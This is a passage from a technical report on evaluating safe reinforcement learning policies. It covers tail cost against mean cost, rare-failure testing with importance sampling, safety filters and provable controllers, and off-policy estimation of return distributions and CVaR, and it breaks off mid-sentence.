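Tetteh and Fleming propose that a method can control the tail when its policy often produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They ran another 200 episodes per policy. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah episode and in 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with median returns above 2,900 in the safe episodes. On PointGoal2 the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

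Part of this explanation is true by definition. If ten or more of the 100 test episodes have a cost above 25, the ten highest-cost episodes are all above 25, and so is their average. A tail-safe policy must therefore keep at least 91 of its 100 episodes within budget. The useful part is that the safe episodes must also earn a high return, because otherwise the policy can only be safe by giving up the task.

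Tetteh and Fleming tested the idea within one type of task by changing the number of hazards on PointGoal1 and keeping OQ-SAC's other settings fixed.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With one hazard, the policy came close to passing and lost no return. With two, it failed to learn the task. Although 94 episodes were within budget, the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177. Each row is a single training run, so the odd result for two hazards may be due to chance, and the general trend is also uncertain.

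The larger comparison has similar limits. Most results rest on three training runs. Each tail estimate uses only ten episodes, so one episode with a cost above 250 is enough to make a policy fail. The tail was controlled in all the running tasks and none of the navigation tasks, but these two kinds of task differ in much more than their cost distributions. For instance, a runner can always slow down, whereas a robot on a crowded floor may have no safe route.

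The tail can be controlled on at least one navigation task. In Ji and colleagues' tests on DoggoPush1, in which a legged robot pushes a box, CPO had a mean cost that rounded to zero and 46% of the return of unconstrained PPO. By the ten-times limit, the worst tenth of those episodes was also safe. The return may still have been poor in absolute terms, because PPO itself often does badly on pushing tasks.

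### How often does the mean hide the tail?

In Tetteh and Fleming's two main sets of results, 11 of 32 combinations of method and task kept mean cost within budget. Eight of these were running policies, and their average tail costs were within budget too. The other three were navigation policies (CPO on PointGoal1, and OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1), and their tail costs exceeded the budget. None of the three earned much return, so an evaluator who required adequate return as well as a mean cost within budget would have rejected them without checking the tail.

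In *BCPPO*, a larger study from August 2026, Hou, Chen and Rui found a similar proportion. They trained seven methods on five tasks, with five runs of each combination. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the mean budget but exceeded it in the tail, and most combinations of method and task produced no such policies. They don't report how many of the 175 met the mean budget, so the share of those policies that exceeded it in the tail could be much higher than 18 in 175.

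Their test differs in other ways. They replaced the benchmark's costs with a small charge for every action and an occasional spike when the robot's sensor readings were large. The charge gives every episode some cost, which narrows the relative gap between the mean and the tail. The average tail cost in their results was at most about three times the mean. They also ran only 20 episodes per policy, so the worst 5% they measured was the single costliest episode.

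BCPPO trains five networks to predict cost, each on a different random selection of the data, and penalises actions on which their predictions disagree. The penalty uses a formula from option pricing, but with fixed settings it reduces to a constant times the standard deviation of the predictions. Disagreement can reveal a shortage of data, but not a random danger that the data already covers well, so Hou and colleagues claim no safety guarantee. On Push1, BCPPO had the highest average return and the lowest average tail cost. On Ant, its return was about a third of PPO-Lagrangian's and its tail cost was less than a third.

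*SHAPO* (2026) provides some evidence that a safe average cost may not always be enough in running tasks either. On versions of Ant and Walker2d, the standard algorithms it tested reduced the average cost without consistently reducing the highest costs, measured at the 95th and 80th percentiles.

### Is 25 a fair limit for the tail?

The algorithms were trained to keep the mean cost within 25, not to limit the tail. A policy with a mean cost of exactly 25 passes the tail test only if every episode has a cost of exactly 25, so failing the test doesn't mean that an algorithm is defective. The test is fairer to methods such as WCSAC, which are trained to limit the tail. Yang and colleagues also applied the same budget of 25 to the mean and the tail.

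The limit is a convention. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses a limit of 200 on one Safety Gym task, and Yang and colleagues use 8 on a simpler one. In the simulator, 26 steps in a hazard are not much worse than 24. A real operator would set separate limits for the mean and the tail, based on the harm a typical episode and a bad one could do.

Even with a tail budget of 100, four times the mean budget, only one of the navigation policies in the two main sets of results would pass. That policy, SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1, has a tail cost of 76 and a return of about zero.

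For some uses, even a strict tail budget is too lenient. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object to limiting expected cumulative cost because a car must keep a safe distance at every moment, and one bad step can cause a collision. They instead aim to keep the system within a safe set of states throughout. The same objection applies to limiting cost in the worst tenth of episodes, since a robot that meets the tail budget may still spend 25 steps in a hazard in every episode.

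## Simulated robots and cars: spread between episodes and rare failures

A simulated robot can repeat a task thousands of times, so researchers can measure how much one policy's return varies between episodes. In some tests, the learner with the highest mean return was also the least consistent. But a failure that happens once in several thousand episodes probably won't appear in a test of a few hundred. Researchers need a directed search to find such failures and a proof to rule them out.

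### Repeating one policy 256 times

Flageat and colleagues call a policy reproducible if its return changes little from one episode to the next. They tested two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, under five conditions. In the basic condition, episodes differed mainly in the robot's starting state. The other four added noise to the robot's actions, observations, rewards or network parameters. They trained each learner ten times per condition and ran every final policy for 256 episodes of 1,000 steps.

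The 256 episodes show how much a single policy's behaviour varies, while the ten training runs show how much the results depend on luck in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) deals with variation between training runs and how to compare algorithms fairly when there are only a few. Flageat and colleagues used that paper's software to summarise their ten runs with an interquartile mean, which ignores the top and bottom quarters. A run that produced an unusually erratic policy could therefore be left out of the summary.

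Their main measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. For returns $R_1,\dots,R_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\,\big|R_i-\operatorname{median}(R)\big|$$

so half of all episodes are closer to the median than this. To compare policies, they subtract the spread σ from the mean return:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi)=J(\pi)-w\,\sigma$$

LCB stands for "lower confidence bound". The weight w is how much mean return a user would give up to reduce the spread by one point.

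SAC and TD3 are standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. ES (evolution strategies) makes many small random changes to the policy's parameters and moves towards the changes that earn more reward. R-ES, a variant built for the study, also favours a low standard deviation over 32 repeated episodes. The standard deviations below are approximate because they come from the difference between published scores at w = 0 and w = 2.

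| Ant | Learner | Mean return | Standard deviation | Mean minus 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | SAC | 6,752 | 1,614 | 3,523 |
| Action noise | R-ES | 4,790 | 58 | 4,674 |
| Basic condition | SAC | 7,269 | 773 | 5,722 |
| Basic condition | R-ES | 5,156 | 20 | 5,115 |

With action noise, SAC's mean return is almost 2,000 points higher than R-ES's, but R-ES ranks above SAC once the weight w exceeds about 1.3. In the basic condition, w must reach about 2.8 before R-ES ranks higher.

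How often the ranking changes therefore depends heavily on w. In their main comparison, Flageat and colleagues use MAD with a weight of 2,000 on Ant and 200 on HalfCheetah, and the leading learner changes in six of the ten combinations of robot and condition. With a weight of 2,000, reducing the spread by one point counts as much as gaining 2,000 points of return, a trade few users would make. With the standard deviation and a weight of 2, the leading learner changes in only one combination, Ant with action noise.

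### Bad episodes that MAD ignores

Flageat and colleagues chose MAD because a few outliers hardly affect it. This is a weakness for safety, because the outliers may be the crashes. In the basic Ant condition, SAC has a MAD of only 1.7. If its returns followed a normal distribution, the standard deviation would be about 2.5, but it is about 773. Its mean return is also 168 points below its median. These figures would fit a policy that loses about 3,700 points, half its usual return, in one of every 22 episodes.

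MAD can also miss the failures of their kitchen robot, which burns the eggs 15% of the time. If all its superb breakfasts score the same, both the MAD and the interquartile range, which they suggest as an alternative, are zero. The LCB would then rank this robot above one with the same mean whose breakfasts are always decent but vary slightly.

They also measured whether the robot behaves the same way in every episode, using the share of time each foot touches the ground. They computed the distance between every pair of episodes and took the MAD of those distances. This measures how much the distances vary, not how large they are. A robot whose episodes all differed from one another by the same large amount would score zero, as would a robot that never changed its gait. The median distance would distinguish the two.

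A second version joins all the states of an episode into one long list and compares the lists. If two episodes had the same gait but were half a stride out of step, their lists would be far apart, but their state histograms would match because the robot visits the same states equally often in both.

### Return histograms for policies trained on records

In *RAMAC*, Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026) trained simulated robots from fixed records on standard running tasks with added random penalties, and plotted the robots' returns. On HalfCheetah, each step above a speed limit has a 5% chance of a 70-point penalty. Hopper and Walker2d risk a penalty when they lean too far, and the episode ends if they reach twice the permitted angle.

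Their main learner, RADAC, minimises

$$L_{\text{imitation}}-\eta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(Z)$$

where Z is the predicted distribution of returns. The first term keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones, and the second raises the average of the worst tenth of predicted returns. RADAC had both the highest mean and the best tail on all six combinations of robot and dataset. The table shows the three datasets that mix expert and mediocre behaviour. On each of them, one rival had both the next-best mean and the next-best tail.

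| Robot | RADAC: mean | RADAC: worst tenth | Next best: mean | Next best: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 917 | 805 | 844 | 754 |
| Walker2d | 1,709 | 573 | 1,309 | 468 |
| Hopper | 1,278 | 801 | 714 | 375 |

The penalty scheme helps explain why the mean and the tail improve together. If HalfCheetah speeds throughout a 200-step episode, it receives ten penalties and loses 700 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 216 points. The penalties lower the return of nearly every such episode, so avoiding them improves both measures. The two might not improve together if a policy's losses all fell in one episode out of twenty.

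The mean and the worst tenth ranked two versions of RADAC differently on Walker2d with records from a learner still in training. A version that only imitated the records had a mean of 617 and a worst tenth of −96, while full RADAC had a mean of 586 and a worst tenth of 128. A version with only the tail term had a mean of −14, and 63% of its actions were far from anything in the records for similar states. Fukazawa and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain why training on the tail also needs imitation. In a given state, moving 1% of a policy's probability to other actions can change the mean of a bounded score by at most 1% of the score's range, but can change the average of the worst tenth by up to 10%.

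The return histograms for HalfCheetah contain 30 to 60 episodes per method. RADAC's returns form a single high band, while ORAAC, an earlier cautious learner, has several peaks and occasional episodes near or below zero. But the worst tenth is only three to six episodes. These also come from three training runs, so a separate peak could come from one bad policy rather than from occasional failures of all three. Colouring the bars by training run would distinguish the two cases.

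RADAC's lead is also less secure than the main results suggest. A second test used 1,000-step episodes and did not select the best checkpoint. On Walker2d with the learner's records, RADAC ranked third of seven methods on mean return and sixth on the worst tenth.

The team also plotted return against violations per episode. On HalfCheetah with expert records, RADAC sometimes got higher returns while breaking the speed limit slightly more often. A step above the limit lowers the return by 3.5 points on average, so speeding raises the return whenever the faster gait adds more than that. Both the mean and the tail of the return can therefore improve while the robot breaks the limit more often.

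### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each episode and the episodes are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large n because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

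| Episodes without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

A failure rate above the bound in the table is still possible, but it would produce a test with no failures less than one time in twenty. The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. It also assumes that the drives are independent, so 100 drives on the same ten road layouts may provide little more information than ten drives would.

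In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 failed in about 0.036% of simulated episodes, or once in 2,800. A test of 256 episodes would contain no failures 91% of the time. Collecting 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%, would take 280,000 episodes. The failures would also barely change the mean return, which would fall by only 0.036% even if every failed episode had a return of zero.

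### Directing tests towards likely failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using a simulated driving agent and a simulated humanoid. Their method concentrates testing on situations where the agent seems likely to fail:

1. Collect episodes from weaker versions of the agent, such as those from earlier in training, which fail more often.
2. Train a network on these episodes to predict failure from the situation at the start.
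3. Test the final agent, choosing situations with a high predicted risk more often.
4. Weight each failure by how often its situation would occur in ordinary testing, relative to how often the search chose it.

They reported finding failures and estimating their rates several orders of magnitude faster than with random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days.

For example, suppose 1% of road situations are hard, the agent fails in 3.6% of those, and it never fails in the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.036%, as for Go2. Random testing would find about one failure in 2,800 drives. If the tester instead draws half of the 2,800 drives from the hard situations, about 50 of them will fail. Hard situations are now 50 times as common as in ordinary testing, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is

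$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i\,\mathbf 1\{\text{drive } i \text{ fails}\}=\frac{50\times 0.02}{2{,}800}\approx 0.036\%$$

Random testing would need about 140,000 drives to find as many failures.

The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, because only the final agent's failures count. But every situation in which the agent can fail must have some chance of being selected. Even then, a poor predictor can make the estimate misleading. Suppose the agent also fails in 0.01% of the easy situations, for a reason that never affected the weaker versions. The true failure rate is then 0.046%. The 1,400 easy drives would contain no failure 87% of the time, and the estimate would be too low, at about 0.036%. In most of the remaining cases, a single failure with a weight of 1.98 would roughly triple the estimate. The method therefore relies on the final agent failing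 in much the same situations as its weaker versions.

### Rare-event testing since 2025

More recent work tries to choose better test situations. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses failures that fall into separate groups, such as when a racing car loses control for two unrelated reasons. A simple search distribution that covers both groups wastes many tests on the harmless situations between them. The method uses a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns simple random noise into realistic situations. It searches in the noise, where the search distribution can match both groups more closely. The tests included simulated racing and a system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground.

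A long disturbance, such as wind that changes throughout a flight, takes many numbers to describe. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses a mixture of bell-shaped distributions that vary freely in only a few directions. With 100 variables, fully describing how they vary together takes 5,050 numbers for each distribution. Five free directions plus a common noise level take about 500, so the search needs fewer examples of failure to fit the mixture.

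*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a bound on the error in a failure probability estimated from a limited number of tests, and states how confident the tester can be in that bound. This extends the idea behind the 3/n rule to tests chosen to find failures.

The Go2 study mixes some ordinary sampling into its search so that every situation can still be selected. It also shows why steering a whole episode is harder than choosing its starting state. Choosing the starting state requires only one weight, but if the search alters every step, the weights multiply. A weight of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a product of about 21,000, while a weight of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate.

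All these methods estimate how often a policy fails in the simulator. The same study predicts "only a handful of failures" in 50 episodes on a real robot. At the simulated failure rate, 50 episodes would produce an average of 0.02 failures, so the real robot must fail far more often or face harder tests.

### A controller that is safe by construction

A designer can also restrict a policy to actions already proved safe. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers there. The policy chooses from a fixed list of gain vectors instead of setting the thrust and torques directly. The numbers in each vector determine how strongly a conventional controller corrects errors in position, speed and orientation.

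They tested the trained policy, two versions that chose at random 10% and 30% of the time, and one that always chose at random from the list. Each of the four flew 40 ten-second rollouts.

| Policy | Mean reward | Gain changes per rollout | Largest pitch angle | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° | 0 |
| 10% random | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° | 0 |
| 30% random | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° | 0 |
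| Fully random | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° | 0 |

The four policies can be told apart by their mean reward but not by their safety records. Based only on its own flights, each policy could have a failure rate as high as 7.2%. If all four had the same failure rate, pooling their 160 flights would lower that bound to 1.9%.

The proof is meant to reduce this to zero. Let z be the drone's deviation from its planned path. For a gain vector k, Tsai and colleagues construct a measure of the error, similar to an energy,

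$$V(z)=z^{\top}P(k)\,z,\qquad \dot V\le -a\,\|z\|^2+b\,\bar r^{\,2}$$

where a and b are positive constants and $\bar r$ limits how abruptly the planned path can change (it bounds the fourth derivative of position). When the error is large, the negative term dominates and V falls. If the designer draws the boundary of the safe region at a high enough value of V, the drone can't cross it from inside. This covers every starting state in the region, including those no test happened to try.

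The guarantee applies only if the drone starts inside the region, every gain vector is stable on its own, and the controller exactly cancels the drone's nonlinear dynamics. Exact cancellation requires a correct model and motors that can carry out every command. The theorem's equations do not include wind or other disturbances.

The proof also has a gap. The matrix P(k) depends on the gains, so each gain vector has its own safe region, and a state inside one region may be outside another. Switching between two controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable. The printed theorem therefore covers a drone that keeps the same gains, but the trained policy changes them 27 times per flight. A single V that works for all the gain vectors would close the gap, and a long enough minimum time between changes could too. Tsai and colleagues describe such a minimum, but the fully random policy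 changed gains in almost every one of its 1,000 steps, so no meaningful minimum can have applied in that test. The evidence for safety under switching is still the 40 flights per policy.

### Safety filters and spikes in the action plot

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compares ways to guarantee safety by changing or restricting a policy's actions. All of them need a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances. For cars, the guarantee is often limited to "legal safety", which does not cover unavoidable collisions caused by other drivers.

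The choice of method changes the shape of the action histogram. Suppose steering angles from −10° to 10° are safe, and a policy's angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8° and a standard deviation of 2°. About 16% of its choices will exceed the 10° limit. In *Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions*, Li, Zhou and Zhu (2023) point out that a normal distribution always gives some probability to actions outside a bounded range. They are most concerned about this in drug dosing.

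| Method | A request for 12° becomes | Effect on the histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Projection to the nearest safe action | 10° | 16% of all actions at exactly 10° |
| Replacement with a random safe action | Any angle from −10° to 10° | 16% spread evenly over the safe range |
| Replacement with a fixed fallback, here 0° | 0° | 16% of all actions at exactly 0° |
| Masking that rescales −20° to 20° into the safe range | 6° | No spike, and the whole histogram moves to around 4° |

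Projection creates a spike at 10° because it maps every larger request, whether for 10.1° or 15°, to that angle. Narrower bins lower the rest of the histogram, but the spike stays at 16%. An evaluator might mistake it for a learned preference for 10°, when it shows how often the filter changed the action. The spike is also exactly at the assumed limit, so if the true limit is 9.5°, all of those actions are unsafe.

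Filtered policies all score 100% on the share of actions inside the safe region, so that measure can't distinguish between them. Plotting the requested actions beside the executed ones shows how much each policy depends on its filter. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that penalising the policy whenever the filter changed its action improved training performance. The policy for Tsai and colleagues' drone can choose only from the approved list, so there is no filter to create a spike.

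## Estimating the whole return distribution from logged data

Researchers can run a policy in a simulator until its rare failures appear, but a hospital or factory usually has only records made under another policy. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses such records to estimate a new policy's mean return. Since 2021, several groups have developed methods that estimate the whole return distribution, including the worst episodes. These methods have worked well in tests where the new policy resembled the one that produced the records. But estimating the tail of the distribution takes far more data than estimating the mean, and the records contain no evidence about actions the old policy never took.

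### Reweighting recorded episodes

Suppose the operators of a chemical reactor choose one heater setting per batch. When the vessel starts cold, they choose high or low power equally often, and when it starts warm, they always choose low. A new policy would always choose high power for a cold start and low power for a warm one. The plant has records of four batches:

| Batch | Start | Recorded setting | Weight | Return |
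|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cold | High | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 10 |
| 2 | Cold | Low | 0 / 0.5 = 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Warm | Low | 1 / 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Warm | Low | 1 / 1 = 1 | 10 |

Each batch's weight is the probability of its recorded setting under the new policy, divided by the probability under the operators' policy. Batch 1 has a weight of 2 because the new policy would choose high power for a cold start twice as often as the operators did. Batch 2 has a weight of 0 because the new policy would never have chosen the recorded setting for that batch.

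Chandak and colleagues use these weights to estimate the cumulative distribution F(x), the probability of a return of x or less. With n episodes, returns $G_i$ and weights $\rho_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat F(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\mathbf 1\{G_i\le x\}$$

The estimated chance of a return of 0 is therefore 1/4 = 0.25. The curve stays at 0.25 until x reaches 10, where it rises to 1.

To see why this works, let h be a complete episode with return g(h), let π be the new policy and let $\pi_b$ be the behaviour policy that produced the records. F(x) is the total probability, under π, of all episodes with a return of at most x. Multiplying and dividing by each episode's probability under $\pi_b$ gives

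$$F(x)=\sum_h P_\pi(h)\,\mathbf 1\{g(h)\le x\}=\sum_h P_{\pi_b}(h)\,\frac{P_\pi(h)}{P_{\pi_b}(h)}\,\mathbf 1\{g(h)\le x\}$$

The last expression is an average over episodes from the behaviour policy, which is what the records contain. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and of probabilities that belong to the environment, such as how the temperature responds to the heater. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel:

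$$\rho=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The evaluator therefore needs no model of the reactor. The estimate is correct on average, but in a small sample the weights may not average 1, so the curve can end above or below 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n makes the curve end at 1 and usually reduces the noise, but it introduces some bias. With only one recorded episode, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate describes the old policy.

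### Several risk measures from one curve

The evaluator can then compute the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR from the curve, using $\rho_i/n$ as the estimated probability of each episode.

| Measure | Recorded batches | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| Variance | 17.2 | 18.75 |
| Median | 5 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The worst half of the new policy's returns consists of a 25% chance of 0 and a 25% chance of 10, so its average is 5. Chandak and colleagues give two formulas for CVaR. The one in their main text is a shortcut for continuous distributions and would give 15 here, higher than any return in the records. The one in their appendix also works when individual returns have positive probability, and it gives 5.

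Uneven weights make the sample less informative than its size suggests. The effective sample size, which Volkers and colleagues used for ventilator records, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\rho_i)^2}{\sum_i\rho_i^2}=\frac{4^2}{2^2+0^2+1^2+1^2}\approx 2.7$$

The four batches therefore give about as much information as 2.7 batches run under the new policy. This figure applies to the sample as a whole, but the estimated 25% chance of a return of 0 depends entirely on batch 3.

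### Confidence bands

Chandak and colleagues also put a band around the curve that contains the whole true curve with a chosen probability, such as 95%:

1. Choose a few values of the return, called key points.
2. At each key point κ, compute $\rho_i\mathbf 1\{G_i\le\kappa\}$ for every episode. The true average of this quantity is F(κ), so a standard confidence interval for an average gives an interval for F(κ).
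3. Make each interval strict enough that the chances of error at all the key points add up to no more than 5%.
4. Join the intervals into a band. A cumulative curve never falls, so a lower limit at one key point also applies to all higher returns, and an upper limit applies to all lower ones.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 100. The band puts the chance of a return of 20 or less between 1% and 8%, and the chance of 60 or less between 15% and 30%. In the worst case the band allows, 8% of episodes return 0 and the next 2% return just over 20, so the worst tenth averages about 4. In the best case, 1% return 20 and the next 9% return 60, so the worst tenth averages 56. CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore between 4 and 56.

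The lower limit on CVaR depends heavily on the lowest return the evaluator considers possible. If that return were −1,000 instead of 0, the same band would give a lower limit of about −796.

All limits taken from one band hold simultaneously, so an evaluator can examine the mean, the median and CVaR without correcting for the number of measures. Resampling the records (the bootstrap) gives much tighter limits, but they are approximate and lack this guarantee.

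The band can also allow for a move to another hospital or plant. If the return distribution there differs by at most ε at every point, the evaluator widens the band by ε on each side. In the example, an ε of 5 percentage points raises the upper limit at 20 from 8% to 13%. The worst tenth of returns could then all be 0. The evaluator can't get ε from the records and has to estimate it from knowledge of the two sites.

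### Tests in simulators

Chandak and colleagues tested their method on a glucose simulator, a recommendation task and a grid in which the agent sees only part of its situation. With about 95,000 recorded episodes, the estimated distributions closely matched the true ones. Tight bounds on the variance and CVaR required more data than tight bounds on the median. For the variance, the general method sometimes needed only a tenth as much data as an earlier, specialised method.

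When users' interests changed over time in the recommendation task, the ordinary band did not adequately contain the future return distribution. A band based on extrapolating the trend from 1,000 past episodes did better, but it widened as interests changed faster.

The tests in which nothing changed over time were favourable to the method. Their behaviour policies mixed the new policy with random choice, and the new policy made up at least half of each mixture. The ratio for a single action therefore could not exceed 2, whereas ratios calculated from hospital records have no such limit.

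The method also requires the probability of each recorded action under the behaviour policy. An automated controller can log these probabilities, but clinicians don't record how likely they were to choose each dose. An evaluator can estimate the probabilities from the data, but then the band loses its guarantee. If clinicians also acted on something missing from the records, such as a patient's appearance, the estimate may remain wrong even with unlimited records.

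### Long episodes and missing actions

An episode's weight is the product of one factor per decision, so small differences between policies compound. Suppose a new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and clinicians take that action 90% of the time. They would agree on all 18 decisions of a DeepVent episode in 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, of episodes. The other episodes get a weight of zero, even if only one decision differs. With 200 decisions, fewer than one episode in a billion would have a nonzero weight.

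Policies that choose at random have a similar problem. If the ratio at each decision is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, its average is 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.25 per decision. After 18 decisions, the average squared weight is about 56, so 1,000 logged episodes give about as much information as 18 episodes from the policy being evaluated.

More records can reduce this noise, but they can't help with an action that the behaviour policy never takes. Suppose a new reactor policy opens a relief valve in 10% of batches, but no operator has ever opened it. The weights of the recorded batches then average about 0.9, so the estimated curve levels off near 0.9 instead of 1. This shortfall is a useful warning, but dividing by the sum of the weights hides it, because the curve then rises to 1 even though it describes only the batches in which the valve stays closed.

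The missing 10% could have any return. In the worst case it is the entire worst tenth, so the only lower bound on CVaR at α = 0.1 is the lowest possible return. The mean is less uncertain because the other 90% of batches still constrain it. The support condition rules this out by requiring the behaviour policy to give some minimum probability to every action the new policy might take. A coverage score can indicate that the condition may not hold, but it can't be used to recover the missing outcomes.

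### One error limit for many risk measures

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, studied problems with a single decision, such as choosing one treatment for a patient. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted curve (cut off at 1) is nowhere further from the true curve than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8\,w_{\max}^2\,\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

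where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. An error in the curve then limits the error in every risk measure that changes smoothly with it. If rewards range from 0 to D, the error is at most Dε for the mean, 3D²ε for the variance and Dε/α for CVaR.

Because of the division by α, tail estimates need many more records. With a largest weight of 2 and 95% confidence, guaranteeing an estimate of the mean to within a tenth of the reward range takes about 14,000 records. Guaranteeing CVaR to the same accuracy takes about 1.4 million records at α = 0.1 and about 140 million at α = 0.01. Actual errors are usually smaller because the limit covers the worst case.

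Quantiles don't have such a limit. Controller B, from the start of the report, returns −80 in 5% of episodes and 100 in the rest, so its 5% quantile is −80. If it failed in 4.9% of episodes instead, the quantile would be 100. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the curve can therefore move the quantile by 180, but it would raise CVaR at α = 0.05 only from −80 to −76.4.

### Adding a model: doubly robust estimates

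Importance weighting discards batch 2, but its cold start is still informative because a model could predict what high power would have done. Huang and colleagues use this information in a doubly robust estimate. Let M(x; s, a) be the model's predicted probability of a reward of x or less after action a in state s, and let M(x; s, π) be its average over the actions that π might choose. The estimate is

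$$\hat F_{\text{DR}}(x)=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[M(x;s_i,\pi)+\rho_i\big(\mathbf 1\{r_i\le x\}-M(x;s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the second corrects that prediction by the model's error on the recorded action. If the model is accurate, the weights magnify only small errors. The correction also removes the model's bias on average, even if the model is poor. If the behaviour policy is also estimated, the result still approaches the truth with enough data, as long as either the model or the estimated behaviour policy does.

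Huang and colleagues tested this on two classification datasets, treating each class label as an action. On one, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth as much data as weighting alone. On the other, the model was poor at first, and the doubly robust estimate did worse than weighting alone in small samples but better in larger ones. The proven error limit for the doubly robust estimate doesn't reflect this improvement. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, it is more than four times as wide as the limit for weighting alone.

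*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to sequences of decisions. It uses the fact that if the next reward is r, the total return is at most x exactly when the return from the next state is at most (x − r)/γ. The estimator works backwards through each episode, applying the model and its correction at every step.

They tested it on 200-step episodes in two tasks, a glucose simulator and a grid in which the agent must avoid a cliff that carries a large penalty. Doubly robust estimates were more accurate than weighting in both. With very few records, the model alone could be more accurate still. In the cliff task, however, the model alone estimated low-penalty episodes well and high-penalty ones poorly, although a safety check most needs accurate estimates of the high-penalty episodes.

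The 2022 study also shows that the accuracy of an estimate depends on which episodes the evaluator counts. Suppose 1% of 10,000 recorded episodes are bad, and each episode has a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Adding up the weights of the bad episodes and dividing by 10,000 gives 1% on average, with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. Doing the same with the good episodes and subtracting the result from 1 also gives 1% on average, but with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. In the cliff task, where high costs are bad, counting the episodes with costs above each threshold gave much better estimates of CVaR than counting those below it.

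No method can escape the problem of uneven weights altogether. Huang and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough, every estimator has some problem on which its average error is at least

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E[\rho^2]}{n}}$$

for a fixed constant c. The corresponding limit for CVaR is larger by a factor of D/α. A good model helps on easier problems, and in one restricted class a perfect model gives the doubly robust estimate the lowest variance any unbiased estimate can have. But even this minimum variance contains squared weights if rewards or transitions are random.

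### Learning the quantiles step by step

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, avoid weights by extending the approach of FQE. Their network takes a state, an action and a level τ between 0 and 1, and predicts the τ-quantile of the return. For each recorded transition, the training target is

$$y=r+\gamma\,f(s',a',u)$$

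where f is the network from the previous round, a′ is an action drawn from the new policy and u is a random level between 0 and 1. Choosing u at random makes f(s′, a′, u) a random draw from the predicted return distribution. FQE would use the predicted mean instead.

At τ = 0.1, the training error is nine times as large for a prediction that is too high as for one that is too low by the same amount, so the best prediction is the value with 10% of targets below it. This network can estimate any quantile, whereas earlier methods learned a fixed set.

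The method works on single transitions and doesn't need the clinicians' action probabilities. Instead, Kuang and colleagues assume that errors measured on the records also limit the errors in the states and actions the new policy reaches, and that the quantile functions produced in each round are smooth. They also need the training error to rise steadily as a prediction moves away from the true quantile. This holds if the targets' probability density is positive and bounded near the quantiles. A reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, with nothing in between, doesn't meet that condition.

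Under their assumptions, they prove that learning the whole distribution takes about as many records as conventional methods need for the mean alone. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error shrinks like

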